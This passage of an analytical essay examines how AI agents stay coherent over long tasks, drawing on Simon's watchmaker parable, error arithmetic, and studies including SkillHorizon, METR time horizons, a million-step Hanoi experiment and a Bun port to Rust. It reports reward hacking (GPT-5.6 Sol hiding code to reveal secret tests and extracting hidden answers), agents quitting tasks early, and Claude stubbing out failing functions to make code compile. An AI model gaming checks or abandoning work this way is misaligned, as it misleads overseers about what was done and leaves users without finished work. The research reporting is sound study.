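If the system has to start again after each error, checking more often makes the task ten times shorter. Keeping the finished work shortens it by a further factor of about 2,300. Both are necessary, since keeping work without checking it would only preserve the mistakes, and together they account for the whole improvement.

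The best result in the table comes from checking every step individually, but blocks become useful when the checks themselves take work. If a check takes as much work as five steps, the total work is equivalent to 6,061 steps when checking after every step and 2,869 when checking after every hundred. Blocks of 20 are best, at 1,528. Larger blocks are also often easier to judge. A programmer can test whether a function gives the right answers, but may have no way to tell whether one line of it is correct.

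### Simon's watchmakers

Herbert Simon, one of the General Problem Solver's creators, used a parable to argue for stable intermediate results. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962), two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make equally fine watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them by phone. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again, and he eventually loses his shop. Hora prospers because he builds stable assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger assembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he answers a call, he loses only the small assembly in his hands.

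With a 1% chance of an interruption at each part, Simon calculated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long as Hora per watch. As Saltzer's notes explain, the true figure is about half that. Tempus needs 2,316,257 steps on average and Hora 1,174, a ratio of 1,973. Simon had in effect counted five steps for each of Hora's attempts at an assembly. Five is the average for interrupted attempts, but nine out of ten of Hora's attempts run to the full ten steps.

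Tempus's total is the 2.3 million in the table's second row. Hora's is a little more than the 1,106 in the third row because he must also combine his 100 small assemblies into a watch, which takes 11 further assemblies. This composition adds about a tenth to his total. Hora also never handles more than ten pieces at once, even at the top level. A coordinator that had to make 100 unchecked hand-offs, each 99% reliable, would succeed only 37% of the time, however good the blocks were. Decomposition can therefore shorten the coordinator's job as well as the workers'.

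Simon used the parable to explain how complex organisms could evolve in the time available. The time needed depends on how many stable intermediate forms there are along the way. *The Architecture of Complexity*, a set of University of Colorado notes on a later version of his essay, records that he compared these forms to clues in problem solving. For example, when a thief hears one of the lock's dials click at the right digit, that digit is a stable intermediate result, and the thief never has to try that dial again.

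The parable makes errors too easy to detect. Tempus and Hora notice every failure immediately and without effort because the watch falls apart. But a wrong patient count in a trial protocol can sit in the document for months while other people build on it.

### Parts that affect one another

Hora can also rebuild one assembly without touching the others. Simon called such systems nearly decomposable, meaning that their parts interact strongly within each subsystem but only weakly between subsystems. Without this property, a failed block can spoil finished blocks, which the system then also has to redo. If each failure spoils one finished block, the average total rises from 1,106 steps to about 1,236. If it spoils five, the total is about 2,350, and if it spoils nine, about 22,800. At ten, each attempt creates more than one new attempt on average, so the work grows faster than the system can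 finish it.

Skill at decomposition does make a difference here. The arithmetic started with the blocks already in place, but in a real task someone has to find boundaries that keep repairs from spreading and leave parts that can be checked. Saltzer warns that it can be very hard to find the right hierarchy among thousands of wrong ones that look equally plausible. A planner who finds it greatly reduces the coherence that any component needs, which supports Christiano and Drexler.

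Their case is much weaker where checks are poor. If a check never rejects a good block and catches 99% of bad ones, the system completes all 1,000 steps correctly 90% of the time. That falls to 35% if the check catches 90% of bad blocks, and to 0.6% if it catches half. Redoing a block also helps only if the second attempt can turn out differently. A system that has misunderstood a block will make the same mistake every time, and a check by the same system may well miss it. Barak and Edelman's distinction between short-term and long-term goals is largely about whether people can check the work as they go.

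Checking blocks also catches only errors that show up inside a block. In the drifting trial, every form would pass. A monthly comparison of the new patients with the kind the trial was supposed to enrol would catch the problem, but that is a check on the whole trial, and it works only if someone keeps track of the original purpose. A short program can do the comparing, but someone still has to decide what to compare and notice when a change of plan has made the comparison obsolete. Skill at splitting the work into parts doesn't guarantee either.

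## Controlled tests of long tasks whose steps are already solved

Since 2025, researchers have tested models on long tasks made up of steps the models already do reliably, sometimes giving them a finished plan. Models that almost always got the first step right usually made a mistake within 15 steps, but copies of another small model completed more than a million steps without an error. The experiments differ mainly in how much of the task each copy of the model had to do by itself.

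### A running total

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gives models a list of five-letter English words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the first two words are "apple" (14) and "chair" (−30), the correct answers are 14 and then −16. The list stays in the prompt and the researchers choose the words, so the model needs neither outside knowledge nor a plan.

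The researchers tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and had them answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest almost always got the first step right. But even the best, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

A small, constant error rate doesn't explain this. By the horizon formula, a model that fails half the time by turn 15 must average about 95% accuracy per step, well below the best model's accuracy on the first step. The researchers also measured each turn separately and found that accuracy fell as the task went on.

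Larger models completed more steps before failing, although most of the smaller ones could do a single step just as well. The task requires no stored knowledge, so the larger models can't have done better by knowing more. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger networks may do the same calculation in several places at once, which would average out some errors. But combining several answers from the same model didn't match the improvement from using a larger one.

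### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The models might have got worse because the conversation was getting longer, or because it contained their own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of those would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model properly updated the previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an old mistake didn't count twice.

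Even when the history contained no errors, the models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone hurts performance somewhat. The models did worse still as the researchers put more errors into the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. This may happen because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a history full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total.

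Models with more than 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy after 100 turns of correct history, but errors in earlier turns still lowered their accuracy. Telling models to check their answers helped only partly. Deleting earlier turns from the conversation worked better.

Self-conditioning violates the horizon formula's assumption that errors in a long task are independent. After a model makes one mistake, it is more likely to make another, even though its instructions haven't changed and the steps are no harder. This is a failure of execution, but not necessarily of long-horizon coherence, because a model can keep trying to add up the numbers while doing it less and less accurately.

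### Adding up a whole list at once

The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models could write out their reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Developers train such models with rewards for correct answers, which may weaken the tendency to continue whatever came before. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons about each new turn afresh.

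The researchers then gave models many words in one turn and measured the longest list each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 (670 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion) couldn't add up more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model based on V3, handled over 100. The table gives the results for four leading models of 2025 and the error rate each result would imply if errors were independent and the model never corrected them.

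| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words | 1 in 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 1 in 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 1 in 540 steps |

At these error rates, GPT-5 would score 99.99% on a test of single steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro would score 99.81%. Few people would notice the difference, but GPT-5 could handle a list 18 times as long. A forecaster who looks only at short tests could therefore miss a large improvement on long tasks.

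The numbers in each list don't have to be added in order, though. A model can add groups of numbers separately and then combine the subtotals, so a list of 2,176 words doesn't require 2,176 steps that each depend on the one before. The results don't show how long GPT-5 could keep going on a task that has to be done in sequence.

### Whether a model fails the same way twice

Running a model several times on the same task and comparing the answers can catch many of its mistakes if they differ between attempts, but not if it makes the same mistake every time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured which kind of error models make as they work for longer.

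They had models attempt each question at least 30 times and divided the error into bias, which comes from the model's average answer being wrong, and variance, which comes from its answers differing from one another. They call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence".

Suppose a coding task has one test, which the model's program passes in 9 attempts out of 10. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average squared distance from a perfect score is 0.1. The model's average score is 0.9, which is 0.1 below perfect, and squaring this gives 0.01 for bias. The other 0.09 is variance, so error-incoherence is 90%. If the program never passes, error-incoherence is zero. For a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so a high figure doesn't mean the model is bad at the task.

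Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions, software problems and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to require more reasoning, so difficulty might have explained the pattern. To check this, the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate on average, but their errors were considerably less consistent.

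Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, although the latter trend was noisy. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging the answers of several attempts reduced it more, because the variance is inversely proportional to the number of attempts.

Error-incoherence is variation in errors between separate attempts at a task. It is easy to confuse with a lack of long-horizon coherence, which concerns the actions within one attempt. If the doctor's drug trial drifted towards healthier patients in the same way every time she ran it, it would have no error-incoherence. A trial that kept to its purpose but had a different clerical error each time would have a lot of it.

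One of the paper's experiments does bear on keeping to a goal. The researchers trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger transformers came closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the transformers learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps. This is some evidence that a model can learn the right goal without pursuing it steadily, though only for a very simple goal.

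### A million steps, one agent each

Voting can remove inconsistent errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested how long a task models can complete with this method, using the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and 20 disks take 1,048,575. Leading reasoning models had usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as researchers added more.

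Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a new agent. The agent's prompt contains a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The agent replies with the next move and the resulting position, and the harness passes both to the next agent.

Several agents attempt each move, and the harness accepts an answer once it has *k* more votes than any other. If each agent is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

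1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*).

The table shows what this implies for the whole puzzle if the agents' errors are independent.

| Lead needed to win | Chance of a perfect solution, 1 error in 1,000 votes | Chance of a perfect solution, 1 error in 100 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | 35% | Practically zero |
| 3 votes | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 votes | Over 99.99% | 98.9% |

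The researchers chose a lead of three votes and used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not write out long reasoning and had an error rate of around 1 in 1,000. The system solved the puzzle perfectly.

The method works only if agents rarely make the same mistake. In two trial runs on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, no move was wrong in both runs. But in the full puzzle, some moves were unusually error-prone, and the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict. The error rate also rose to about 10% for answers longer than about 700 tokens. The harness therefore discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format instead of trying to repair them. Even so, one move took 18 rounds to settle.

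Voting also takes many more attempts if each agent has to make many moves. At 99.9% accuracy per move, an agent would get 10,000 moves in a row right about once in 22,000 attempts, so the harness would have to run a huge number of them to collect enough matching answers. This may help explain why voting on complete answers helped so little with Sinha's lists. Voting on each move removes an error before the next agent can build on it. Fresh agents also have no record of their own mistakes to imitate.

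The experiment shows that a system can complete a very long task even if none of its components stays coherent for more than one step. This supports Christiano's side of the argument about long tasks. But the puzzle suits the method unusually well, because a new agent can learn everything it needs to know about the past from the positions of 20 disks. A coordinator joining the doctor's trial in its second year would need to know far more, including what the team had promised regulators and why it had rejected one of the clinics, and someone would have to decide what to include in the handover.

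People also did most of the decomposition. Meyerson and colleagues decided what counted as a step and put the strategy in every prompt to test execution separately from insight. They describe finding good decompositions automatically as an open problem. Kar and Kumar (2025) object in *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving for Robust Long Horizon Tasks* that real workflows rarely have known boundaries between steps. A model could probably have supplied the strategy for this puzzle, since models suggested it more often than any other when asked. That would be much less likely for a task with no well-known solution.

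### Business tasks built from supplied skills

*SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested a case between these extremes, in which the agent receives the skills it needs but has to organise the work itself. Its seven simulated businesses cover finance, equipment maintenance, social media campaigns, logistics, research reviews, company documents and manufacturing. Each has 6 to 12 written skills, which explain when to use them, what inputs they need, what to do and what the result should be. Some skills include a script that does the calculations.

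A program chains these skills into tasks. In finance, for example, one skill converts payment records to a standard format, and another adds up the converted records. The agent can close a stage only when all of that stage's records are ready and the previous stage is closed, and it must close every stage before the final release. If the agent chooses the wrong table for matching account names, the script still runs, but the mistake passes into the totals and can spoil the release.

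The program lengthens a task by adding more work of the same kinds and connecting it to the existing work. A new job may need results from several earlier jobs, including some from near the beginning. In some tasks, a change partway through makes finished work out of date.

Liu and colleagues made 1,050 tasks and first had a program that follows fixed rules complete every one, which showed that the tasks were possible. They measured the workload by counting the tokens in the program's tool calls and the results it got back. The tasks come in five sizes, with upper limits from 64K to 1M tokens. The smallest document tasks involve 6 to 10 pages, and the largest involve 52 to 105. Each agent could make as many tool calls as the program had needed, plus an allowance for mistakes.

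The table gives the percentage of local goals, such as finishing one page, and of whole tasks that each model completed.

| Model | Local goals, 64K | Local goals, 1M | Whole tasks, 64K | Whole tasks, 1M | Whole tasks, all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 95.5% | 73.4% | 90.0% | 52.4% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 94.3% | 48.9% | 82.9% | 22.9% | 50.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.9% | 56.1% | 74.8% | 26.2% | 47.1% |
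| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.3% | 21.3% | 78.6% | 8.1% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.9% | 34.1% | 51.4% | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| Average | 90.4% | 46.8% | 75.5% | 22.3% | 46.2% |

A longer task offers more chances to make a mistake, so whole-task success can fall even if the agents stay coherent. If a 1M task were like 16 separate 64K tasks in a row, Grok would complete only 19% of the 1M tasks, but it completed 52%. The other models also did better than this calculation predicts. This is partly because the tasks vary so much. For example, Grok completed every document task at every size, which raises its average.

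The fall in the percentage of local goals completed is more informative. If an agent were as good at each goal in a long task as in a short one, that percentage would stay about the same at any length. Some of the fall occurs because later goals depend on earlier ones, so one failure can block several others, but agents also gave up more often as tasks got longer.

### Stopping with most of the work undone

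Liu and colleagues examined failed tasks that the agents had chosen to end. They measured how often an agent stopped with less than a quarter of the local goals completed and more than half of its tool calls left. This happened in 2.4% of these tasks at 64K and 54.0% at 1M. The 1M rate was 83.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which typically stopped with 96% of its calls unused.

In one document task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to stop after finishing 11 of 81 pages and using 172 of its 1,715 tool calls. When the harness asked whether it was sure it wanted to end the entire task, it confirmed. It had not run out of context, and the harness had not yet summarised any of its earlier work. It had a list of the pages, and the remaining ones needed much the same procedure as those it had finished. This is one of the clearest cases in these experiments of an agent that can do the parts and has a workable way to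 divide the task, but stops before finishing it.

Other failures came from how agents combined steps. In the social media tasks, agents sometimes ran a script correctly and submitted its exact output to the next stage, which rejected it. Usually the agent had left out a required earlier source or used out-of-date figures for how often an audience had seen the company's posts. The next stage rejected 3.4% of these exact outputs in the smallest tasks and 16.5% in the largest.

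Agents also became worse at recovering from failure. When a piece of work failed a check, they fixed it within seven further checks 87.9% of the time at 64K and 73.0% at 1M. An agent's next piece of work passed its first check 77.2% of the time when a summary had removed earlier results that the agent needed, and 84.5% of the time when those results were still in the context. With more attempts, the gap shrank to 2 percentage points. Agents therefore had to do some extra work when details were lost from the context, but they could usually look the information up again.

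Length alone didn't determine how hard a task was. Grok completed 83% of the largest logistics tasks, including one with 256 bookings that took 3,571 tool calls, 170 of which produced errors. But no model completed any of the largest research or manufacturing tasks, which were in the same workload band. The document tasks, which Grok always completed, mostly repeat one procedure. The research tasks require the agent to build up evidence over several rounds, and the manufacturing tasks require coordinating production across many orders.

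### The same model in another harness

GPT-5.6 Sol's last place is weaker evidence than it looks that skill at breaking down new problems doesn't bring coherence. Sol had scored 92.5% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but its low score here depends heavily on how Liu and colleagues ran it. They asked for a medium level of reasoning from every model and limited most of them to 8,192 tokens per response, including any reasoning the provider reported, while DeepSeek could use 32,768. These limits don't explain why Sol did worse than Grok, which had the same ones, although they might hurt some models more than others.

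Changing the harness made a much bigger difference. The researchers reran Sol on 50 of the finance tasks, ten of each size, in OpenAI's Codex harness, also with medium reasoning. Sol completed 42 of the 50, compared with 9 in the original harness. Codex had no web search, command line or sub-agents in this test, so Sol didn't succeed by writing a program or delegating the work.

Switching to Codex changed several things at once. In the original harness, Sol had to write its tool calls in a special format, while Codex let it call the business tools directly. Codex also has its own way of summarising long conversations, and the researchers accessed the model through a different provider route. Nobody knows which of these changes mattered most. The researchers repeated only finance tasks, and only with Sol, so nobody knows how it would rank against the other four models in Codex either.

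The comparison shows that Sol's original score was not a limit of the model. On the same tasks, the same model stayed on course far more often in one harness than in the other. Long-horizon coherence in this case depended on both the model and the harness, as ARC-AGI-3 scores also suggest. To show that a model can have one skill without the other, a researcher would have to test it in several good harnesses and find that it failed in all of them.

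### A small business in simulation

*Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, tests whether an AI agent can stay coherent over a long series of easy decisions while running a simulated vending machine. The benchmark was partly a response to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had suggested that long-term coherence might be what AI systems lacked to do most remote work. Backlund and Petersson reasoned that if each small job is easy, a failing business probably reflects an inability to stay coherent over time.

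The agents' performance often got worse over time. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that every model in the original tests had runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops. A run can exceed 20 million tokens, far more than the models of the time could read at once, so the harness and its memory tools affect the result here too.

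*AutoVend* (2026) reports that Vending-Bench 2 extends the simulation, in which agents run vending machines, to a full year. In a version called Arena, several agents compete, each with its own machine. These tests are closer to real work than adding up numbers is, because an order placed today affects the company's stock and cash for weeks. But they judge an agent mainly by how much money it makes, which also depends on how well it sets prices and chooses products. An agent could work steadily and still do poorly because of bad business decisions, or make a good profit despite long periods of confusion.

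### Errors that nobody notices

Sinha's running total and the Towers of Hanoi have one right answer at each step, and a short program can find it. The researchers chose such tasks to test how reliably a model works without that program. Having a single right answer makes errors much easier to identify than they are in most projects. The scoring is also stricter than in real life, since one wrong total counts as failure even if the model could have noticed and corrected it. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for executing long real-world tasks.

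When an agent has more freedom in how it does a task, a mistake can look like progress. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" instead of searching the staff directory. It then sent someone else a question addressed to Alex and waited 81 turns for a reply.

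They also used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to trace the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original error typically entered about 18% of the way through a run and became visible much later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but the agents usually ignored it. Going back to an earlier point would have been enough to prevent the failure in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the agents would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

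These figures come from a single AI annotator and only from failed runs, so they don't show how often agents fail this way. They still suggest why the million-step method might not transfer. Voting removes random mistakes, but not a false belief that every agent has inherited from the one before. If an early agent wrongly records that Alex Turner has received the question, a hundred new agents will probably all vote to keep waiting.

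Tests with one right answer per step can't reveal drift like that in the doctor's trial, where each admission was defensible, because a run in which every step is correct always reaches the goal. SkillHorizon comes closer to testing for such drift, since its requirements can change partway through and an agent has to revise finished work. But its designers wrote the rules for which work a change affects, and a program can check whether the agent followed them.

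## Observations of deployed agents and the forecasts drawn from them

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produces the best-known measure of the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Unlike SkillHorizon, which gave agents the skills they would need, METR gives them only the task. An agent has to find the steps, do them and stay on course, and METR's measure combines all three in one score.

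### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR estimates the length of most of its tasks by paying experienced programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to attempt them, and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task's length is two hours. Each agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this predicted chance is 50%.

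A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. The people METR timed were new to each project, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new freelancer does in two hours than to what an experienced employee does.

METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because each problem could go to a different copy of the model. It looks for tasks that are harder to divide, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. A model therefore can't get a long time horizon just by cutting work into independent pieces.

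In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks and recalculated the horizons. The new horizons were 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, 1 hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3.6 hours for GPT-5 and 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In May, METR gave only a lower bound for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, "at least 16 hours", because its tasks can't measure longer horizons reliably. People had completed and timed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR estimated the length of the rest.

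The growth rate seems more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a consistent error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. A tenfold increase in human time is also not equally difficult for AI at every length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that getting from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

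### From half the time to four times in five

A company that wants to hand over work without checking it needs an agent that succeeds more than half the time. METR uses the same curve to estimate an 80% horizon, which is much shorter than the 50% horizon. The horizons in the table come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data in October 2026, after METR had corrected a statistical mistake that affected its January figures. The last column uses the horizon formula, under which an agent with a constant error rate would have an 80% horizon 32% as long as its 50% horizon.

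| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon at a constant error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) | 95 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) | 114 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) | 232 minutes |

All three models fall well short of the last column, so they fail at more short tasks than slips at a constant rate would explain. The comparison is rough because METR chose the shape of the curve in advance, but METR's raw results show something similar. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR reports that GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A task that an agent fails on every attempt probably contains a part it can't do or requires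 a split it can't find. A time horizon therefore depends on which parts an agent can do and which splits it can find, as well as on its coherence.

### Eleven hours or 270

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives Sol a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval is this wide because discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

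METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. At the growth rate since 2024, the gap between the lowest and the highest equals more than a year of progress, so a forecast could depend more on how the forecaster scores cheating than on what Sol did without cheating.

In November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include some that are far longer and some that are more open-ended. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. The models also had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Designing an evaluation means deciding what to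 measure and which tasks would measure it, which is close to what Roitblat calls formulating a problem.

### Why capability and horizon rise together

Models that do better on general tests also tend to have longer horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that each five-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, corresponds to a doubling of the 80% horizon. This correlation alone does not show that general capability brings the ability to stay on course, or the reverse.

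Test scores and horizons can rise together without one causing the other. AI developers have made models larger, trained them on longer tasks and built better harnesses, and each of these changes can improve both. Similarly, phone cameras and storage improve together each year because manufacturers work on both, though they could have improved only one. A better harness alone can make a large difference, as Codex did for Sol on SkillHorizon's finance tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's measure, attributes the growth in horizons to a combination of greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, better reasoning and better use of tools.

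Written reasoning is another shared cause. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's 50% horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes when it answers without writing out its reasoning. METR measured horizons of hours for weaker models that could write out their reasoning and use tools. The tasks differ and the estimate is rough, but much of the recent growth in horizons may come from letting models work through problems in writing.

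*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* tried to separate the causes by testing persistence, dexterity and adaptability with simple generated tasks. The adaptability test and three others correlated at more than 0.8 with scores on real software problems. One test of about ten steps also predicted results on many tests that take hundreds of steps.

A common factor like Spearman's *g* could explain the adaptability test's correlation of 0.95 with the software scores. If adaptability and software skill each correlated at 0.975 with general capability and had no other connection, they would correlate at 0.95 with each other. The study's error bars were large, and its proposals include testing more models. Even a correlation of 0.95 is uncertain in a small sample. With six models, for instance, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.6 to 0.99.

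The ten-step test is the more interesting result. If models differed much in an ability that only long tasks require, a test this short should have been a poor predictor of performance on long tasks. At least among the models in this study, those that did better on the short test also seem to have done better on long tasks, whatever the cause.

### Who divided up the work

Reports of agents doing real work often give the length of the job and leave the division of labour to the reader. Jarred Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, is unusually open about it. Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript, and Sumner wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. He thinks this would have taken three engineers about a year. With a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, it took 11 days and about $165,000 of model use at list prices. (Sumner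 works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun.)

Sumner made the main decisions about how to split the job. He chose to convert everything at once instead of gradually, and to imitate the old code closely instead of improving it. Claude then did the work in about 50 workflows. It first drew up a guide to translating between the languages, then translated 1,448 files, fixed the compiler errors, got Bun's commands to run and worked through the failing tests. Within a workflow, one copy of Claude typically wrote the code, two more looked for faults and another applied the corrections. At peak, 64 copies were running at once.

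Claude did some of the splitting at a lower level. The new version had to consist of about 100 separate units, and some of the code had circular dependencies. At Sumner's request, Claude worked out where each piece should go and then moved it.

Sumner also watched the output for problems for most of the 11 days. Two minutes into the full translation, copies of Claude began to undo one another's work with commands that affected shared files. Later, when Claude had to make every unit compile, it replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders. Sumner noticed both problems and had the instructions changed.

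He had another advantage that few projects share. Bun's existing tests make more than a million checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so he could use them to check whether the new version behaved like the old one. They missed at least 19 new bugs, which the team has since fixed. The port met the conditions under which Simon's watchmaker Hora prospers: the files could be translated almost separately, finished work stayed finished, and the checks existed before the job began. The port shows that a system made of Claude, a harness, a test suite and an engineer can stay coherent for 11 days, but it gives little evidence of how long Claude could do so alone.

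OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by August 2026, agents across its research organisation ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. The agents succeeded more often in July than in January, but people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes people deciding what to do while several agents take on bounded pieces of the work.

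These figures don't show why people stepped in. A researcher may have corrected a bad plan, reminded an agent of the goal, or changed her mind about what she wanted. The small share of planning is also ambiguous, because a plan is much shorter than the code that carries it out, and researchers may prefer to do the planning themselves.

OpenAI calls its current system an automated research intern, meaning it can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By March 2028, the company hopes to have an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and need less supervision. Much of the difference is that the researcher would have to formulate and divide problems itself.

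### Research without a plan from the researchers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents that harder job. They used the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data in a table no longer resemble the data a model expects. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission, giving one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

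The agents did all the engineering themselves. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues polled beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The reviewers thought the agents' opening hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents' first division of the problem was therefore reasonable, but they had trouble when they needed to revise it.

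The agents abandoned hypotheses after testing them on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on the second question discarded six approaches within 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist instead of trying a seventh. The AI reviewer built into the harness never accepted a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, even though the reviews gave them good reason to start again.

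The agents also lost track of their instructions. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both final papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, and both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents lost some instructions when the harness compressed their context.

The harness also had a bug that wiped one agent's working context 14 times and the other's five, but the bug probably doesn't explain the result. The two agents' papers were about equally bad, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when the researchers gave it the second question in Codex. Sol did manage its money differently, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days.

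Soares argued that an agent must keep dividing a long task as results come in. These agents divided their problems sensibly on the first day and badly on every later one. They are only a partial example of decomposition without long-horizon coherence, because they may have borrowed their opening ideas from the literature. If they did, the first day tested their knowledge more than their skill at splitting a new problem.

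Two papers are also a very small sample. The reviewers knew they were grading an AI's work and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some members of the core team acknowledge having publicly doubted that runaway self-improvement is near. The co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgment or were stuck on their first idea.

### What each reading implies for a forecast

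On the identity reading, general capability is the same thing as skill at decomposition, so a forecaster can predict it from a single curve of scores on a good decomposition test. If long-horizon coherence is part of general capability, it should improve at the same pace, and a rule like Naam's five points per doubling should hold for office work as well as on benchmarks.

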